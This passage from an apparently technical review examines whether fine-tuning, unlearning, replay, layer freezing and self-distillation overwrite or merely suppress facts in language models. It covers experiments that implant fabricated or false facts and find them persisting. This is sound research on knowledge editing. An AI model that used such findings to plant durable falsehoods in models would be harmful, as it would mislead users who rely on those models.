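These experiments can't show whether correction recovered the original capitals or taught them again, because the correction text named the same capitals that the researchers tested. Using the split from Zheng and colleagues, researchers could train a model on false capitals for many countries, correct half of them and test the rest. If the true capitals returned for the uncorrected countries, the model must have stored them. But the corrected half must not reveal the answers for the other half. In Tian and Rizoiu's replacement study, each set contained 11 countries whose capitals had been shuffled among them. Correcting five would leave six capitals for six countries, so a model could do fairly well by guessing among the unused names. A larger set, with false capitals taken from outside the set, would avoid this.

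Researchers should also give the same retraining to a model that never knew the facts, to show how much the retraining adds by itself. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used a similar baseline, comparing models that seemed to have forgotten facts with a model that had never learned them. The first group seemed to have forgotten when tested with the wordings used in training, but on new wordings they still predicted the facts better than the baseline model, by an average of 2.82 nats. Recovery tests also need new wordings, because retraining might restore only the phrases it contained.

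Learning speed could provide separate evidence that the original fact survives. Suppose researchers teach one copy of a falsely trained model that the capital of France is Paris, and another copy that it is Lyon. If the first copy learns much faster, the weights probably kept some link between France and Paris. Hetherington and Seidenberg relied on a similar comparison in early neural networks. But Paris is also a more common word and a more typical capital than Lyon, so the comparison would need many countries, and replacement cities that are about as easy to learn as the true capitals.

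### How long contradictory facts last

An older study suggests why leaving out a falsehood isn't enough to remove it. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun and colleagues inserted absurd claims while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions. One claim was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. They wrote 200 versions of each claim and tested whether the model could predict unusual words such as "Uranus" and "toilet" from the text before them.

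The model still predicted such words 10,000 steps after the last insertion. Even ten presentations were enough for it to retain some of them. The researchers also wrote sensible passages with the same unusual words, and passages with the words in random order. The model forgot both kinds much faster than the absurd claims.

Sun and colleagues suggest that facts last longest when they are surprising but not random. This is plausible, but they used only five claims, and predicting a word in a familiar passage is an easier test than answering a question about it. The model might complete the sentence about mammals and still explain evolution correctly when asked.

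They also found a way to keep the absurd claims out. Every $\tau = 500$ steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the changes to the weights and reversed the rest:

$$\omega_t \leftarrow \omega_{t-\tau} + M \odot (\omega_t - \omega_{t-\tau})$$

Here $\omega_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$, $M$ is 1 for the changes to keep and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With these *sparse updates*, the model's accuracy on the unusual words fell to nearly zero, but its performance on the ordinary instructions barely dropped.

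The likely reason is that the claims were rare. They made up between one in 1,600 and one in 50 of the training examples, so over 500 steps the ordinary instructions probably produced most of the large changes. The procedure selects changes only by size, so it would probably erase a rare correction as readily as a rare falsehood. It might also preserve a falsehood that dominated training, as in the corpus Churina and colleagues used.

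### Facts written one after another

Later training can still make a model stop using an implanted fact. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, most of which conflicted with its existing knowledge of the world. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained the model on each fact using either one statement in two formats or 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

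After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if every fact had come as a repeated statement, and 46% if the facts had come with varied examples. To find out why, the researchers tested different ways of teaching one fact and the ten that followed. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points, but how they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

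Repeated statements also changed the weights more, so smaller updates might explain part of the benefit. Restricting successive updates to more separate directions had little effect. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the restriction and 44.4% without it, though the updates overlapped very little even without it.

The model partly retained the facts it had stopped using. In 54 cases under repeated training, it failed every question about an earlier fact, yet the log-probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of the increase it had gained when the model learned that fact. More than two thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact the model learned later.

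This pattern looks like the common shift that Palit and colleagues described, with new answers displacing old ones that are still stored. But log-probability is an indirect measure, because later training on similar statements could make all statements of that kind more probable. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the facts are recoverable. They also found that, even with varied examples, average accuracy on an unrelated set of 100 tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

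### Removing scientific claims

Scientists sometimes retract a paper after a model has learned its claims, and it would then be useful to remove those claims from the model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests removal on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and on other claims from computer science and medicine. The papers came from a public corpus used to train the OLMo models.

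They wrote different kinds of questions about each claim and divided the questions into two sets. They then trained the model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on the other. If this training had removed the claim itself, the model should have done worse on both sets.

The table shows the share of exact-match answers for the retracted papers before and after unlearning. It covers gradient difference, which Fore and colleagues also used, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the unwanted answers as inferior. Both versions also trained the model on material it should keep.

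| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% | 58.8% → 58.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, NPO | 87.9% → 62.8% | 84.6% → 75.1% | 58.8% → 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 84.6% → 67.9% | 76.2% → 75.4% | 64.8% → 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

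Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular questions and leave the claims mostly intact. The first three rows support this, but the last does not, because forgetting carried over strongly to the other questions. However, the model in that row also lost almost 14 percentage points on MMLU, so the method may have damaged its general ability to answer questions.

Claims from original training can therefore be hard to remove, which makes it more plausible that a true fact would survive fine-tuning on a contrary corpus. The comparison is loose because these methods didn't train the model on a different conclusion. Removing a retracted claim from a model also doesn't add the information that it was retracted, which the model needs in order to warn a user who asks about the paper.

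### Replaying old data

The most direct way to protect old facts is to include some of them in later training. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ordinary training on new people left the model with 11% accuracy on the old ones. Replaying 20% of the old data raised this to 77%, and replaying 50% raised it to 81%. The replayed 20% could account for at most 20 of the 77 points, so replay must also have kept many other facts accessible.

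Replay requires access to the old data, which the developers of many models don't publish, and training on it takes extra computation. Replay also protects facts less well when the new data contradicts them. Tian and Rizoiu's smaller models came to favour the false capitals even though their training text also repeated the true ones.

Replay can still allow legitimate corrections if developers first remove outdated claims from the old data. Otherwise the model trains on both the old and new versions, and the one it states may depend on which is more common. Outdated claims are easy to remove from a list of capitals but hard to remove from web text, where the same claim can appear in thousands of wordings.

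### Freezing part of the model

Freezing some weights during training requires no old data. Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers, where they believed most of the damage to task alignment began. The best version raised the model's accuracy on the people it had learned about earlier from 11% to 44%, well below what replay achieved. Freezing more layers made the model learn new facts more slowly.

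They tested the effect on corrections by teaching Llama 3 8B ten successive batches of knowledge edits and measuring how many it gave correctly at the end. With ordinary training, it gave 62.5% correctly. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised the score to 70.9%, probably because the model forgot fewer of the earlier edits. Freezing more layers throughout made the edits harder to learn, and the score fell below that of ordinary training, to 53.8% with three layers frozen and 51.5% with six.

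Kaplan and colleagues froze different components instead of whole layers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested it on known facts they had left out of training.

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

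When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. It did learn the question format, so the method suits developers who want to change how a model answers without changing the facts it states. The method would probably block true corrections as well as false claims. But the experiment tested only facts that were new to the model, and training on text that contradicts an old fact might still weaken the old answer through the attention weights. Nief and colleagues found that the attention output matrices helped to produce newly trained facts in some models.

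### Staying close to the earlier model's outputs

*Self-distillation* lets all the weights change but penalises changes in the model's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as the *teacher*. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts while minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)\right)$$

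averaged over the tokens in each batch. The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the teacher's, where $z$ stands for the logits. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how much the comparison concentrates on the most likely tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on untrained known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training. Methods that limited changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy on the old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. On realistic instructions, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. It requires extra computation, mainly because the teacher also has to process every batch.

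Kaplan and colleagues didn't test self-distillation on contradictory facts, but the loss suggests what would happen. With $\tau = 1$ and a single-token answer, suppose the teacher gives each possible answer $i$ the probability $q_i$. If the model can fit this example without affecting any others, the loss is lowest when

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1+\lambda q_{\text{new}}}{1+\lambda}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda q_i}{1+\lambda} \;\text{ for every other answer}$$

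For an unknown fact, the teacher might give no answer more than 5% probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the new answer then ends with at least 50% and every other answer with at most 2.5%. But if the teacher gives the old answer 95% and the new one almost nothing, the new answer ends with about 50% and the old one with 47.5%. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 in this second case makes the old answer more likely, at about 63% to 33%.

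At the settings Kaplan and colleagues used ($\lambda = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$), a similar calculation with only two possible answers gives the new answer a probability of about 63%. The model would therefore still learn a fact that contradicts what it knows, but the new answer's lead would be much smaller than for an unknown fact. The penalty against a contradiction is stronger when the model is more confident in its original answer, whether the new answer is false or correct.

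Developers could reduce this problem by applying the penalty only to text unrelated to the correction. This would protect other facts and let the corrected one change freely, but developers would need to know in advance which claims are corrections. Self-distillation will also help preserve a falsehood if developers save the teacher after the model has learned it.
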